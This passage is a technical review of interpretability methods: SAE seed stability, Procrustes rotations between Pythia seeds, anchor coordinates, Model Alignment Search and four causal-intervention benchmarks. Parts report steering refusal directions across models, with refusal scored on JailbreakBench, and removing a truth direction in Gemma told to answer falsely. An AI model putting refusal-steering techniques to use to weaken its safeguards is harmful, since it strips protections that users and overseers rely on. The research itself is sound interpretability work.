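Changing the training can also make seeds agree more. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*. Because the decoder directions have a fixed length, the penalty acts only on the encoder. Among entries that survived training, the share that met Paulo and Belrose's strict definition across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

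Much of this increase comes from having a smaller dictionary. At k = 40, only about 1,700 of 16,384 entries survived, so the number of shared entries rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller increase than in the percentage. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 entries would learn similar features, but they did not train one. The dictionaries without the penalty were also unusually unstable. Fewer than 10% of their directions had a cosine above 0.7 with a counterpart, whereas Lim and colleagues found most entries stable at the same layer of the same model at k = 64. The penalty might therefore help less where training already gives more consistent results.

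They also tested whether the surviving entries make better steering vectors. A language model judged whether the steered text had moved toward the entry's description. The success rate was 6.3% for the ordinary dictionary and 13.0% for the penalised one. All 300 entries sampled from the ordinary dictionary had a valid description, but 115 of the 300 from the penalised dictionary did not and were left out. If all 115 had been counted as failures, the penalised dictionary's rate would have been 8.0%.

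### Pooling dictionaries

Instead of changing the training, the researchers who trained the 96 GPT-2 dictionaries combined several of them into one.

1. Go through the entries of all the source dictionaries in order, and keep an entry only if its cosine with every entry kept so far is below 0.7.
2. Estimate how often each kept entry reappears among the source dictionaries.
3. Use the 16,384 entries with the highest reappearance probabilities as the starting point for a new SAE.
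4. Train the new SAE briefly, on about 2 million tokens instead of the usual billion.

With a modest number of source dictionaries, nearly all the selected entries were stable. After the brief training, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and remained competitive on standard benchmarks. Starting from the entries that reappear least often gave a worse result than starting from random weights. A dictionary can therefore be stable without losing much reconstruction quality, at least if there is enough compute to train several dictionaries first.

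The procedure keeps one seed's version of each direction instead of averaging them, and the order of the entries determines which version it keeps. Suppose three entries lie in a plane at 0, 40 and 80 degrees. If the entry at 0 degrees comes first, the procedure drops the one at 40 and keeps the one at 80. If the entry at 40 degrees comes first, it drops both of the others.

More importantly for a shared subspace, the method selects entries that recur individually, so it drops directions that don't, even if their span recurs in every dictionary. The brief training seems to recover some of these directions. In one run, every selected entry started with a reappearance probability of about 0.3 or more, but some had lower values by the end, which suggests that less stable directions help with reconstruction. One could keep the recurring span deliberately by applying meta-PCA to the subspaces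 spanned by each dictionary's unstable entries.

### How much of a direction's effect dictionary entries carry

None of this shows that stable entries carry the causal effect of a particular feature. Earlier researchers had found a direction that separates true statements from false ones. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared this direction with the entries of a published dictionary at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer incorrectly and asked it whether factual statements were true or false. Removing the direction from the activation flipped 18.1% of the model's answers.

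They then removed groups of 16 dictionary entries, subtracting each entry's direction multiplied by its strength.

| Removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| 16 entries that best reproduce the direction's reading | 17.6% |
| 16 entries ranked highly by both cosine and gradient | 12.1% |
| 16 entries most closely aligned with the direction | 6.8% |
| 16 entries to which the output is most sensitive | 5.4% |
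| 16 random entries | 0.7% |

The entries most closely aligned with the truth direction were thus a poor choice, because an entry can point in that direction but rarely fire on these statements. The first group of 16 did better because Tiwari and colleagues chose it by fitting the reading along the truth direction, d·h, as a sum of the entries' contributions. Each contribution depends on how strongly the entry fires as well as on its alignment. Only three entries in this group were also among the 16 most aligned.

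Random entries are a weak control because most entries are inactive on any given statement, so removing them changes almost nothing. The most aligned entries are a stronger control. Removing them took away 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the group chosen by cosine and gradient, but flipped fewer answers. The cosine-and-gradient group's advantage shrank when the researchers ranked the entries on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, where 28 entries chosen by both rankings flipped 12.2% of answers and 28 chosen by alignment alone flipped 8.5%.

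The ratio of 12.1% to 18.1%, about two-thirds, is not a recovered fraction in the earlier sense, because the reference is the removal of one direction rather than whole-state patching, and the entries are not parts of that direction. Removing 96 entries ranked highly by both measures flipped 31% of the answers, well above the 18.1%, while removing 126 flipped only 10%. Removing an entry also deletes its component perpendicular to the truth direction. Nearly all the flips with 16 such entries were from "True" to "False", so the removal pushed the model toward one answer and did not make it more honest. The study used one dictionary, so it did not test whether another seed would have supplied an equally good group of 16.

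### Entries that never fire

A dictionary entry can closely match a feature's direction and still have no effect. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a small network that represents 22 known features in eight dimensions. In a well-trained dictionary, every feature had an entry with an absolute cosine of at least 0.90. Two of these entries had absolute cosines above 0.999 but never fired when their feature was present, so removing them had no effect.

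In a deliberately degraded dictionary, 17 of the 22 best matches never fired. Bal summarises this by saying that up to 77% of the features that pass the 0.90 threshold have matches that never fire, but the 17 include matches below the threshold. In a later run with fixed numerical settings, 18 features passed the threshold, and three of their matches never fired. A first test on a published GPT-2 dictionary was too small to give a reliable rate, because only seven of 83 concepts had an entry with a cosine of at least 0.5. One of those seven entries never fired.

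In the well-trained dictionary, both failures had the same cause. The small network had too few dimensions for its features, so it stored pairs of features in opposite directions along one line. The SAE learned one entry for each line, and since strengths can't be negative, the entry fired for only one of the two features. Pushing the activation the opposite way along the line still raised the other feature's output, by 203 to 310 times as much as it changed the remaining outputs on average. An interchange intervention along the line would therefore work for both features, because it transfers the signed coordinate d·h instead of the entry's strength.

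## Aligning networks trained from different seeds

A dictionary trained from a new seed describes the same network, so researchers can compare its entries directly with the old ones. But a network trained from a new seed usually has different coordinates. If five networks carry the same feature in randomly rotated coordinates, meta-PCA gives the same eigenvalues for their directions as for five unrelated features. Researchers therefore have to map the networks' coordinates onto each other before they can find out whether the networks share the feature.

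### The Procrustes rotation

To fit a map, one runs two networks on the same text and stores their activations at the same layer. Let the rows of A be the activations of network 1 and the rows of B those of network 2, in the same order of tokens and with each network's mean subtracted. The Procrustes rotation is the matrix R that minimises

‖BR − A‖², subject to RᵀR = I,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Since rotating B does not change its length, this is the same as maximising trace(RᵀBᵀA). If BᵀA has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, the solution is R = UVᵀ. For example, if network 2 has the activation (−y, x) wherever network 1 has (x, y), R is the quarter turn that undoes this. (R may also include a reflection, but researchers still call it a rotation.)

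An activation h of network 2, written as a row, becomes hR in network 1's coordinates, and a direction d, written as a column, becomes Rᵀd. After rotating every network's directions into the coordinates of a single reference network, we can average them or apply meta-PCA to them as if they all came from that network.

A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it cannot correct for a network that stores one feature more strongly relative to the others. High-variance directions dominate the fit, and R is largely arbitrary in directions where the activations hardly vary.

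If two networks are rotated copies of each other, the same R must also work at every layer, because all layers read from and write to the same residual stream. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) aligns the weights of two transformers under this condition, using one orthogonal matrix for the whole residual stream and separate reorderings of the neurons and attention heads in each layer. Fitting a new R at each layer is more permissive.

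### Moving a dictionary between networks

McCann fitted such layer-by-layer rotations for two sets of networks. The small networks are two-layer transformers with 64-dimensional activations. They read strings of three types of bracket and predict the nesting depth and whether the string is still valid. Five of them share input and output weights, which McCann copied from the first trained network and froze. Another five share no trained weights. The larger networks are nine versions of Pythia-70m, a language model with 512-dimensional activations, which the research group EleutherAI trained from different seeds.

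The experiment tested whether an SAE trained on one network works on another.

1. Train an SAE on one network's activations.
2. Apply it to another network's activations and measure the explained variance, which is negative if the reconstruction is worse than always predicting the mean.
3. Fit R on one batch of activations from both networks.
4. Rotate the second network's activations and apply the same SAE again.

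McCann also measured how strongly each entry's firing in one network correlated with its firing in the other on the same tokens. The table gives the range over layers. The small networks' results come from the five that share input and output weights.

| Measure | Small networks | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance without rotation | below 0 | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Explained variance after rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
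| Explained variance on matched noise | 0.94 to 0.98 | – |
| Firing correlation without rotation | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Firing correlation after rotation | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

Explained variance similarly rose in the five small networks without shared weights, from between −1.53 and −0.58 to between 0.965 and 0.987. McCann concludes that transformers with the same architecture and training task compute the same function in coordinates that differ by a random rotation (the rotation hypothesis).

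### Reconstruction without matching features

The noise in the table is Gaussian, with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. It contains no brackets or features, but the SAE reconstructs it almost as well as the rotated activations. On the small networks, high explained variance therefore mostly shows that the rotated activations have the right covariance. A rotation could produce that covariance by lining up the two networks' main axes of variation, even if the features along those axes were different.

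A useful control would be a rotation that maps one network's principal components onto the other's in order of variance, without using information about which activations belong to the same token. If this rotation recovered as much explained variance as the Procrustes rotation, the Procrustes result would not be evidence of shared features. McCann reported neither this control nor a noise baseline for Pythia.

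On language models, a single direction can also dominate explained variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that the first principal component accounts for 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layer of ten language models. The share is 93% in Pythia-160M, a larger relative of Pythia-70m. A few extremely large activation values, which can occur on almost any text, cause this. In Qwen2.5-7B, the paper's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. If Pythia-70m resembles Pythia-160M in this respect, a rotation could reach an explained variance of 0.93 by aligning only one direction. Reporting the explained variance outside the first component would show whether the rotation aligns more than that.

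The firing correlations are more informative, because they depend on whether the same entries respond to the same tokens. On Pythia, rotation raised them from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, so the networks share structure that the rotation recovers. But a correlation of 0.44 means that the two networks share only 19% of the variance in an entry's firing. Between 15% and 51% of entries, depending on the layer, had a correlation above 0.5. By comparison, applying the SAE to its own network gave correlations of 0.96 to 1.00 on the small networks.

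On Pythia, the residual left after rotation is larger than the part that the rotation recovers, although McCann describes it as small. Some of the loss may come from the SAE, since a slight error in an activation can push an entry below its firing threshold. The rest could come from features that the networks store at different relative strengths, or that only one of them has.

### How random is the rotation?

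To test whether the rotations are random, McCann measured their distance from the identity matrix. For a rotation in n dimensions,

‖R − I‖² = 2n − 2·trace(R).

The trace of a random rotation averages 0 and has a standard deviation of about 1. In 512 dimensions, a random rotation's distance from the identity should therefore be 32.00, give or take 0.03. Across 56 combinations of network and layer, the Pythia rotations had a mean distance of 31.99, and 80% of them lay between 31.94 and 32.03. The closest reordering of the coordinates was hardly nearer to these rotations than the identity was, so the networks do not simply have the same coordinates in a different order.

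The small networks fit the prediction less well. In 64 dimensions, a random rotation should give a distance of 11.31, give or take 0.09. The networks with shared input and output weights had distances of 9.4 to 10.7, which correspond to traces of about 7 to 20. McCann expected this shortfall because the shared weights fix some directions. The networks without shared weights had distances of 10.80 to 11.25, which McCann counts as a match because they are within 5% of the prediction. But a distance of 10.80 means a trace of almost 6, which a random rotation would practically never have. One possible reason is that all the small networks receive the same fixed position signals, which occupy six dimensions.

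McCann also compared the eigenvalues of the Pythia rotations with those of random rotations and found no difference (p = 1.000), but this test can miss structure in a rotation. The eigenvalues of a rotation lie on a circle in the complex plane, and those of a random rotation are spread almost evenly around it. The eigenvalues are also evenly spread for a fixed, non-random rotation that shifts every coordinate by one place, so that entry 1 becomes entry 2 and so on.

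A random-looking R is not evidence that the features correspond. If we paired each activation in one network with the activation of an unrelated token in the other, the fitted R would probably look random too. The Pythia result shows that the networks have no preferred coordinates in common, which is why we align them, but we need other evidence that they share features.

The coordinates also change during training. For one Pythia network, McCann compared layer 3 after 3,000 and 143,000 training steps. The SAE from one stage explained −0.86 of the variance in the other stage's activations without rotation and 0.73 with it, compared with 0.907 for an SAE on its own stage's activations. The rotation's distance from the identity was 16.81, about half the distance for rotations between seeds. By the formula above, a typical direction then has an average cosine of 0.72 with its rotated version,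 so the two stages still share much of their coordinate system. This is a single comparison, and McCann calls it the most dubious part of the experiment in *Features of SAEs are universal*, a forum post summarising the work.

### Dictionary directions that match without rotation

McCann's comparison of SAE features is hard to reconcile with random rotations. McCann trained a separate SAE on each network and compared their decoder directions without first aligning the networks. At Pythia's intermediate layers, at least 99% of entries had a cosine above 0.5 with some entry in the other network's dictionary, and the average best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. If the networks' coordinates differ by a random rotation, their feature directions should too. Since each dictionary has 4,096 entries in 512 dimensions, a typical entry's best match should then have a cosine of only about 0.16.

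McCann's explanation is that the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated coordinates. But an SAE has to reconstruct each activation in its original coordinates, so rotating a network's features would rotate the decoder as well as the encoder. The agreement is also high between two dictionaries trained on the same network, even though Paulo and Belrose found that a dictionary's entries often change with the seed.

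A simpler explanation would be that all the SAEs started from the same random weights. With eight times as many entries as dimensions, a dictionary can reconstruct activations fairly well without moving its directions far from where they started. Two dictionaries would then match regardless of what the networks had learned. McCann does not state whether the SAEs shared an initialisation. Retraining them from different random weights would test this explanation, as would comparing each trained dictionary with its own starting weights.

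Some ways of comparing dictionaries do not depend on the coordinates. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) pairs each entry in one model with the entry in another model whose firing correlates most strongly with it on the same tokens, then compares the geometry of the paired entries. One of its measures correlates the distances between all entries in one model with the corresponding distances in the other. Rotating either model does not change this measure, and it also works for models of different widths, such as Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m.

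The paired entries had more similar geometry than randomly paired ones in the middle layers of several pairs of models. However, Lan and colleagues kept only pairs whose entries shared a keyword among the five tokens on which each fired most strongly, and they left out entries for punctuation and spaces. These filters raised the scores considerably. The result applies to entries with a recognisable counterpart, and it does not show that swapping paired entries between models would have the same effect.

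### Causal tests of the rotation

McCann also ran two causal tests. In one, McCann computed three difference-of-means steering vectors in one Pythia network, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, and added them unchanged to the other networks. The vectors changed the output there 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original network.

McCann calls this inverted transfer, but measured the effect with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output distributions with and without the vector. That divergence is never negative, so it cannot show whether the output moved in the opposite direction. The vectors may just have disrupted the other networks, as a random vector of the same length might.

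It is not yet known how much of a direction's causal effect survives a Procrustes rotation between the Pythia networks. Rotating the vectors before adding them would settle this. McCann recommends rotation as a fix but tested only unrotated vectors, and *Features of SAEs are universal* lists better steering after rotation among its predictions.

The other test compared the parts of the small networks that share input and output weights. McCann aligned each network's weights with those of the first by searching over rotations and the order of heads and neurons. He then replaced the output of each of ten components with its average to measure how much the network depends on that component. These effects correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 between the first network and each of the others, whereas the correlation would be 1 for exact rotated copies with correctly matched heads. Networks can therefore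 behave almost identically, and have activations that a rotation aligns well, while differing in how much they depend on each component.

### Anchor coordinates

Fitting rotations becomes awkward when models differ in width. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, avoid this problem by describing each direction through its relation to a fixed set of prompts, called anchors. They used 300 anchors from 15 groups of benchmark questions.

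1. Run a model on the anchors and store the activation at the last token of each, at one chosen layer. Subtract the mean of the 300 activations and scale each to length 1. These are the rows of a matrix Z with 300 rows.
2. Compute a direction d for a behaviour, such as refusal, as the difference of means between 100 positive and 100 negative prompts, and scale it to length 1.
3. Compute Zd, the direction's 300 cosines with the anchors. These are its anchor coordinates.
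4. Average the anchor coordinates from several models to obtain one vector c for the behaviour.
5. For a new model with anchor matrix Z′, compute Z′ᵀc. This is a direction in the new model's own activation space, so it can serve as a steering vector there.

Rotating a model's activations leaves these cosines unchanged. Suppose one model has the anchors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8). A second model, rotated by a quarter turn, has the anchors (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and the direction (−0.8, 0.6). In both models, the direction's anchor coordinates are (0.6, 0.8), so averaging these coordinates makes sense even though the original directions are perpendicular.

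The last step is not an exact inverse, because converting a direction d to anchor coordinates and back in the same model gives ZᵀZd rather than d. This stretches d along the axes on which the anchors vary most and loses any part of d outside the anchors' span, which has at most 299 dimensions, while the models' activations have 3,584 to 5,120.

Kim and Han computed directions for ten behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy, toxicity and mathematics, in five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Between the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models, the anchor coordinates for the same behaviour had an average cosine similarity of 0.79. Gemma-2-9B's average similarity with the other four was only 0.19, and it was slightly negative for factual questions and scientific reasoning.

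The stretching makes the chance level for these cosines hard to judge. For example, the directions (0.3, 0.954, 0) and (0.3, 0, 0.954) have a cosine of 0.09, but if the anchors vary ten times as widely along the first axis as along the others, the cosine in anchor coordinates is about 0.91. The cosines between different behaviours would therefore be a better baseline than 0. Kim and Han show in a plot that most behaviours form separate clusters, so the stretching is unlikely to explain all of the agreement.

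They also chose each model's layer to make the cosines between models as high as possible. Choosing layers this way makes 0.79 somewhat optimistic and requires labelled examples from every model, including the one they later treat as new. The choice made little difference for detection, where using a layer five-eighths of the way through every model worked about as well.

### Detection and steering in a new model

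For detection, Kim and Han trained classifiers on the anchor coordinates of prompts in the source models and applied them to a held-out model. On held-out models other than Gemma, the classifiers identified which of the ten behaviours a prompt belonged to with 83% accuracy, compared with 10% by chance. They distinguished positive from negative examples with an average AUROC of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Gemma, the figures were 16% and 0.74.

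Some of this success may come from the classifiers recognising which data set a prompt came from. Each behaviour has its own source of prompts, and some behaviours take their negative examples from another source. For instance, the negative examples for toxic internet comments were news articles, and the AUROC was 1.00. The AUROC was lower for two behaviours whose positive and negative examples came from the same data set, at 0.88 for positive and negative sentiment and 0.77 for anger and joy. The classifiers also used the prompts' full anchor coordinates, so they tested the shared coordinate system but not the averaged directions.

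To steer Mistral-7B, Kim and Han averaged the directions of the other four models, mapped them into Mistral-7B and added them at strengths from −5 to +5. The table compares the change in the behaviour's score between −5 and +5 with the changes produced by a direction computed on Mistral's own labelled examples and by one random direction.

| Score in Mistral-7B | Averaged direction | Mistral's own direction | Random direction |
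|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, original data set | +0.22 | +0.31 | +0.03 |
| Refusal, JailbreakBench | +0.43 | +0.44 | +0.07 |
| Refusal, XSTest | +0.46 | +0.55 | +0.02 |
| Positive sentiment | +0.23 | +0.50 | +0.07 |
| Anger minus joy | +0.53 | +1.17 | −0.12 |

The averaged direction had between 45 and 98% of the effect of Mistral's own, although the average included no labelled examples from Mistral. This is direct evidence that a direction pooled across separately trained models can have a causal effect in another model. The averaged direction did not help on two measures of social bias, where neither direction had a consistent effect, or on mathematics, where a strong push in any direction, including the random one, eliminated most of the accuracy.

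Here, a response counts as a refusal if a safety classifier judged it safe, so an incoherent answer could also count. The comparison measures the effect of adding a vector, not the effect of a swap, so it does not give a recovered fraction.

Using more source models improved detection in Mistral only slightly. Average accuracy was 71% with one source, 83% with two and 84% with all four. The one-source average was low mostly because Gemma alone reached only 47%, while the other three each reached 78 to 80%.

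### Model stitching

Model stitching fits the map between two networks by its effect on the output, whereas Procrustes rotations and anchor coordinates are computed from activations alone. Researchers run network 1 up to some layer, transform its activation h₁ with a map T, and give T(h₁) to the remaining layers of network 2. They keep both networks frozen and train T so that network 2's output matches what network 1 would have produced.

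A successful stitch shows that h₁ contains enough information to produce the right output through network 2, but not that the two networks represent this information in the same way. T replaces the entire activation, so it only has to produce one activation in network 2 that leads to each output. It can also use parts of h₁ that network 1 never uses. Earlier researchers stitched together networks trained on notably different tasks, which suggests that stitching succeeds too easily to be good evidence of a shared mechanism.

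### Model Alignment Search step by step

*Model Alignment Search* (MAS; Grant, 2025) combines stitching with DAS. It gives each network i its own matrix Qᵢ = aᵢUᵢ, where Uᵢ is orthogonal and the number aᵢ adjusts the overall scale. Multiplying an activation by Qᵢ puts it into common coordinates, the first k of which are meant to carry the shared information.

1. Freeze the networks and choose a site, a rank k and what to transfer. This can be one variable, such as a count, or everything that affects the output.
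2. Choose a base activation b from network i and a source activation s from network j. The two inputs can differ, and so can the networks' tasks.
3. Replace the first k common coordinates of the base with those of the source and rotate back. If D keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to 0, the new activation is Qᵢ⁻¹[(I − D)Qᵢb + DQⱼs].
4. Let network i finish its run and compute the cross-entropy for the output that the hypothesis predicts.
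5. Do this for every ordered pair of networks, including each network with itself, and train all the matrices on the average loss. For N networks, this is (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ L(i, j), where L(i, j) is the loss for swaps from j into i.
6. Test on new pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy of the worst direction.

Suppose network 1 stores a count y as the first entry of its activation, while network 2 stores 2y as its second entry. Then Q₁ can be the identity, and Q₂ can swap the two entries and halve them. Let the source be (3, 5) from network 1, with count 3, and the base be (7, 8) from network 2, with count 4. Q₂ maps the base to (4, 3.5) in common coordinates. Replacing the first coordinate with the source's 3 gives (3, 3.5), and inverting Q₂ turns this into (7, 6). The count in network 2 is now 3, and the unrelated entry is still 7.

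With two networks, swaps can go from network 1 to network 2, from network 2 to network 1, or within either network. Training on swaps within a network is ordinary DAS, and it favors maps whose first k coordinates carry the information that the network uses. The swaps between networks also require the same value to have the same coordinates in both. MAS reports the lowest of the four accuracies, so a map that works in only one direction scores poorly. If the accuracies were 99, 98, 97 and 60%, MAS would report 60%, although their average is 88.5%.

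Unlike a Procrustes rotation, MAS ignores differences in activation that do not affect the output, however large their variance. But its cross-entropy loss can favour a subspace with more effect than the whole activation, as in DAS. Grant acknowledges that MAS is not guaranteed to remove irrelevant activity and tries to limit the problem by keeping k small. For cases where researchers can record one network but not intervene on it, as is often true of a brain, Grant adds the counterfactual latent loss described earlier.

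### Counting networks

Grant tested MAS mainly on gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that process one token at a time and store all information from earlier tokens in a single vector, here with 128 entries. In the main task, a network receives 1 to 20 object tokens and then a trigger, and must produce as many response tokens as there were object tokens, followed by an end token. A swap counts as successful only if every predictable token after it is correct, so the network must stop at the right point.

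A GRU's later output depends on earlier tokens only through its memory vector, so swapping all 128 dimensions of that vector within a network must succeed. Grant's more informative result was aligning two GRUs trained from different seeds with as few as 4 dimensions. The accuracy was similar to that of DAS within one network, so requiring the subspace to work in both networks did little to reduce accuracy.

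Stitching was nearly perfect even at rank 2, but this does not mean that the networks share a two-dimensional code, because a stitch can write a simplified version of the count into network 2 and discard everything else. A MAS swap, by contrast, has to work alongside the 124 coordinates that remain from the base. MAS may therefore need the extra dimensions to match what each network normally uses.

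The comparison between GRUs and transformers shows that similar activations can be misleading. Their activations scored as fairly similar on two standard measures, which compare the distances or similarities between inputs in each network, but MAS could not transfer the count between them. Earlier work had found that these transformers recount the tokens at every step, so changing the activation at one position does not change the count at later steps. For such cases, Grant uses a version of MAS that swaps the activations at every position up to a chosen token.

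Conversely, one of the measures gave a low similarity between the input embeddings of GRUs that differed only in their seed, although MAS transferred the behaviour between these networks well. The score was near its maximum when Grant used a different correlation coefficient, so the low value came partly from the measure.

### Different codes for the same number

MAS can also test whether networks trained on different tasks represent a number in the same way. Grant trained GRUs on variants of the counting task in which the correct number of responses was the count modulo 4 or the count rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. DAS found a count variable in the networks for each task, but MAS transferred it less successfully between tasks. Because DAS succeeded within the networks, a missing count variable or an unsuitable site does not explain the weaker transfer.

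A further experiment used GRUs trained on written arithmetic, such as "4 + 3 = 7, + 11 = 18". These networks track two numbers, the running total and how many operations remain. The count from the main task transferred well to the number of remaining operations but less well to the running total. Part of the difference came from the range of values, since totals go up to 20 and there are at most 10 operations. When Grant used only totals from 1 to 10, accuracy rose but stayed below that for remaining operations. The running total did transfer between two arithmetic networks, so MAS could find it. The GRUs therefore seem to use one code for counting up or down by one and another for arithmetic.

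This matters for pooling because a single label, such as "number", can refer to several representations. A search trained on all these networks at once would have to compromise between those representations, and comparing the pairwise accuracies first shows which networks belong together. Grant made a similar comparison using copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, some trained further on toxic text and others on non-toxic text. Swaps between two toxic copies worked better than swaps between a toxic and a non-toxic copy. But swaps between two non-toxic copies did not work significantly better than the mixed swaps, so the method only partly separated the two groups.

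### From pairs to larger groups

MAS needs only one matrix per network, so ten networks need 10 matrices, compared with 90 for stitching in both directions or 45 for a separate Procrustes rotation between each pair. There are still 100 swap directions.

Grant tested only pairs of networks, however, and notes that adding more could either worsen the alignment or help to isolate what they all share. Aligning every pair would not guarantee that the whole group can be aligned. Suppose network 2 stores a count in two separate subspaces, both of which affect the output. Its alignment with network 1 could use one copy and its alignment with network 3 the other. Both alignments would work, but network 2 would share a different subspace with each network. Training one matrix per network on all nine swap directions at once would force network 2 to use the same subspace for both. If no such subspace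 existed at the chosen rank, swaps would work poorly in at least one direction.

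## The methods compared on the same tasks

The experiments described so far used different tasks, networks and metrics, so their scores can't be compared to find which method works best. Four benchmarks each test several methods on the same data: CausalGym and RAVEL from 2024, and MIB and AxBench from 2025. The original rankings on the two older benchmarks are now mostly of historical interest, but later researchers have reused RAVEL's data and re-examined CausalGym's scores.

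### What the four benchmarks reward

For each of CausalGym's 29 grammar tasks, Arora and colleagues used 400 training pairs to find one direction for each method, layer and part of the sentence. They tested each direction on 100 other pairs. At each layer, they kept the largest change in log odds that a swap at any part of the sentence caused, then averaged these values over the layers. The resulting score increases with the size of the effects and has no upper limit.

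In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a swap can change one attribute of an entity and leave the others alone. If the base prompt is about Paris and the source prompt is about Tokyo, swapping the continent should make the model complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia" but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The score is the average of how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same. A swap with no effect would score 50%, as would one that always transfers every attribute.

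*MIB* includes RAVEL's questions about cities and adds multiple-choice questions, two-digit addition and indirect object identification. It scores methods by IIA on every task except the last, where it uses squared error in the logits. It reports each method's score at the best layer and its average over layers. A method gets a better average by changing the answer at many layers, including those where swapping the whole activation does not change it.

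*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measures steering instead of swapping. For each of 500 concepts, the researchers added a vector to a model's activations while the model followed ordinary instructions. A second language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but 2, 2 and 0 give 0. Steering therefore scores well only if it adds the concept without ruining the text. The researchers chose the steering strength for each concept on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

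| | CausalGym | RAVEL | MIB | AxBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Grammar, 29 tasks | Change one attribute, keep the others | Change one variable in a computation | Express a concept in a response |
| Model for the scores below | Pythia-6.9b | Llama2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B and 9B |
| Metric | Change in log odds | % on new entities / new prompts | IIA in %, average over layers (best layer) | Rating, 0 to 2 |
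| DAS | 9.95 | 56.5 / 57.3 | 73 (82) | – |
| DAS also trained to keep other attributes | – | 60.1 / 65.6 | – | – |
| Mask over single coordinates | – | 52.2 / 49.8 | 67 (77) | – |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 48.8 / 50.9 | – | 0.098 |
| Difference of means | 2.91 | – | – | 0.239 |
| PCA | 1.81 | 39.5 / 39.1 | 59 (75) | 0.105 |
| k-means | 1.87 | – | – | – |
| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | 0.27 | – | – | – |
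| SAE | – | 48.6 / 46.8 | 59 (71) | 0.165 |
| Whole state | – | 40.5 / 39.5 | 53 (70) | – |
| Random direction | 0.01 | – | – | – |
| ReFT-r1 | – | – | – | 0.543 |
| Prompting | – | – | – | 0.894 |

The MIB column averages the results for all eight variables tested in Llama-3.1-8B; MIB also tested GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma-2-2B. The AxBench column averages the results from two layers in each model. CausalGym tested nine Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

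DAS or a variant of it scores highest on all three benchmarks that include it, but DAS trains its subspace to produce the same outputs that these benchmarks score. To check how much this matters, Arora and colleagues repeated the search with arbitrary answers, for example "dog" in place of "he" and "give" in place of "she". They defined selectivity as the effect on the real answers minus the effect on the arbitrary ones. In the six models with at least 160 million parameters, the probe was more selective than DAS. In Pythia-6.9b, selectivity was 3.79 for the probe, 2.85 for the difference of means and 2.48 for DAS.

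On RAVEL, only DAS and its variant scored clearly above 50%, the score for a swap that has no effect. The variant adds a loss that penalizes changes to other attributes, which helped more on new prompts than on new entities. Its subspaces used about 4% of the dimensions. Larger subspaces generally changed the intended attribute more often but also disturbed the others more. All five supervised methods had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude, so the difficulty probably lies in how the model stores these attributes.

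AxBench shows that a direction can detect a concept well but steer poorly. Probes distinguished texts with the concept from texts without it at an average AUROC of 0.940, but they were among the worst steering vectors. ReFT-r1, which trains one direction both to detect the concept and to make example responses more likely, steered best of the methods that add a vector. Training on the output was not enough by itself, since a vector trained only to make the responses more likely scored 0.026 for steering. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any of the vectors.

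### Selecting components with a trained mask

PCA and sparse autoencoders produce many directions without indicating which ones carry a given variable. To compare them with DAS, MIB trains a mask, which is one number mᵢ between 0 and 1 for each component. With principal components pᵢ, the swapped activation is

b + Σᵢ mᵢ(pᵢ·s − pᵢ·b)pᵢ.

Gradient descent adjusts the mask to make the predicted output more likely, as in DAS, but leaves the components fixed. For a sparse autoencoder, the mask applies to the entries' strengths, and MIB adds back the base activation's reconstruction error. The result is b + Σᵢ mᵢ(zᵢ(s) − zᵢ(b))dᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction of entry i.

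The PCA and SAE scores in MIB therefore depend on supervision. The components come from activations alone, but the selection uses the labels and the network's output. A mask can therefore have more effect than patching the whole activation, as DAS can, but it cannot rotate the components. Suppose a feature lies along (0.6, 0.8) and an unrelated feature along (0.8, −0.6). A mask that selects both coordinates transfers both features. If the inputs differ only in the first feature, a mask that selects only the second coordinate transfers 64% of that feature and also shifts the unrelated one. DAS can find the direction (0.6, 0.8) directly.

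The gap between DAS (73 in the table) and a mask over single coordinates (67) thus estimates what free rotation adds. Using PCA or SAE components instead of single coordinates made the mask's results worse on average, but this depends on the amount of data. On the multiple-choice task, which has only 110 training questions, the mask over principal components averaged 53 for the position of the correct answer in Llama-3.1-8B, against 77 for DAS. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions with 2,251 for training, the corresponding averages were 72 and 74. *MIB* suggests that the multiple-choice data set was too small to yield good principal components.

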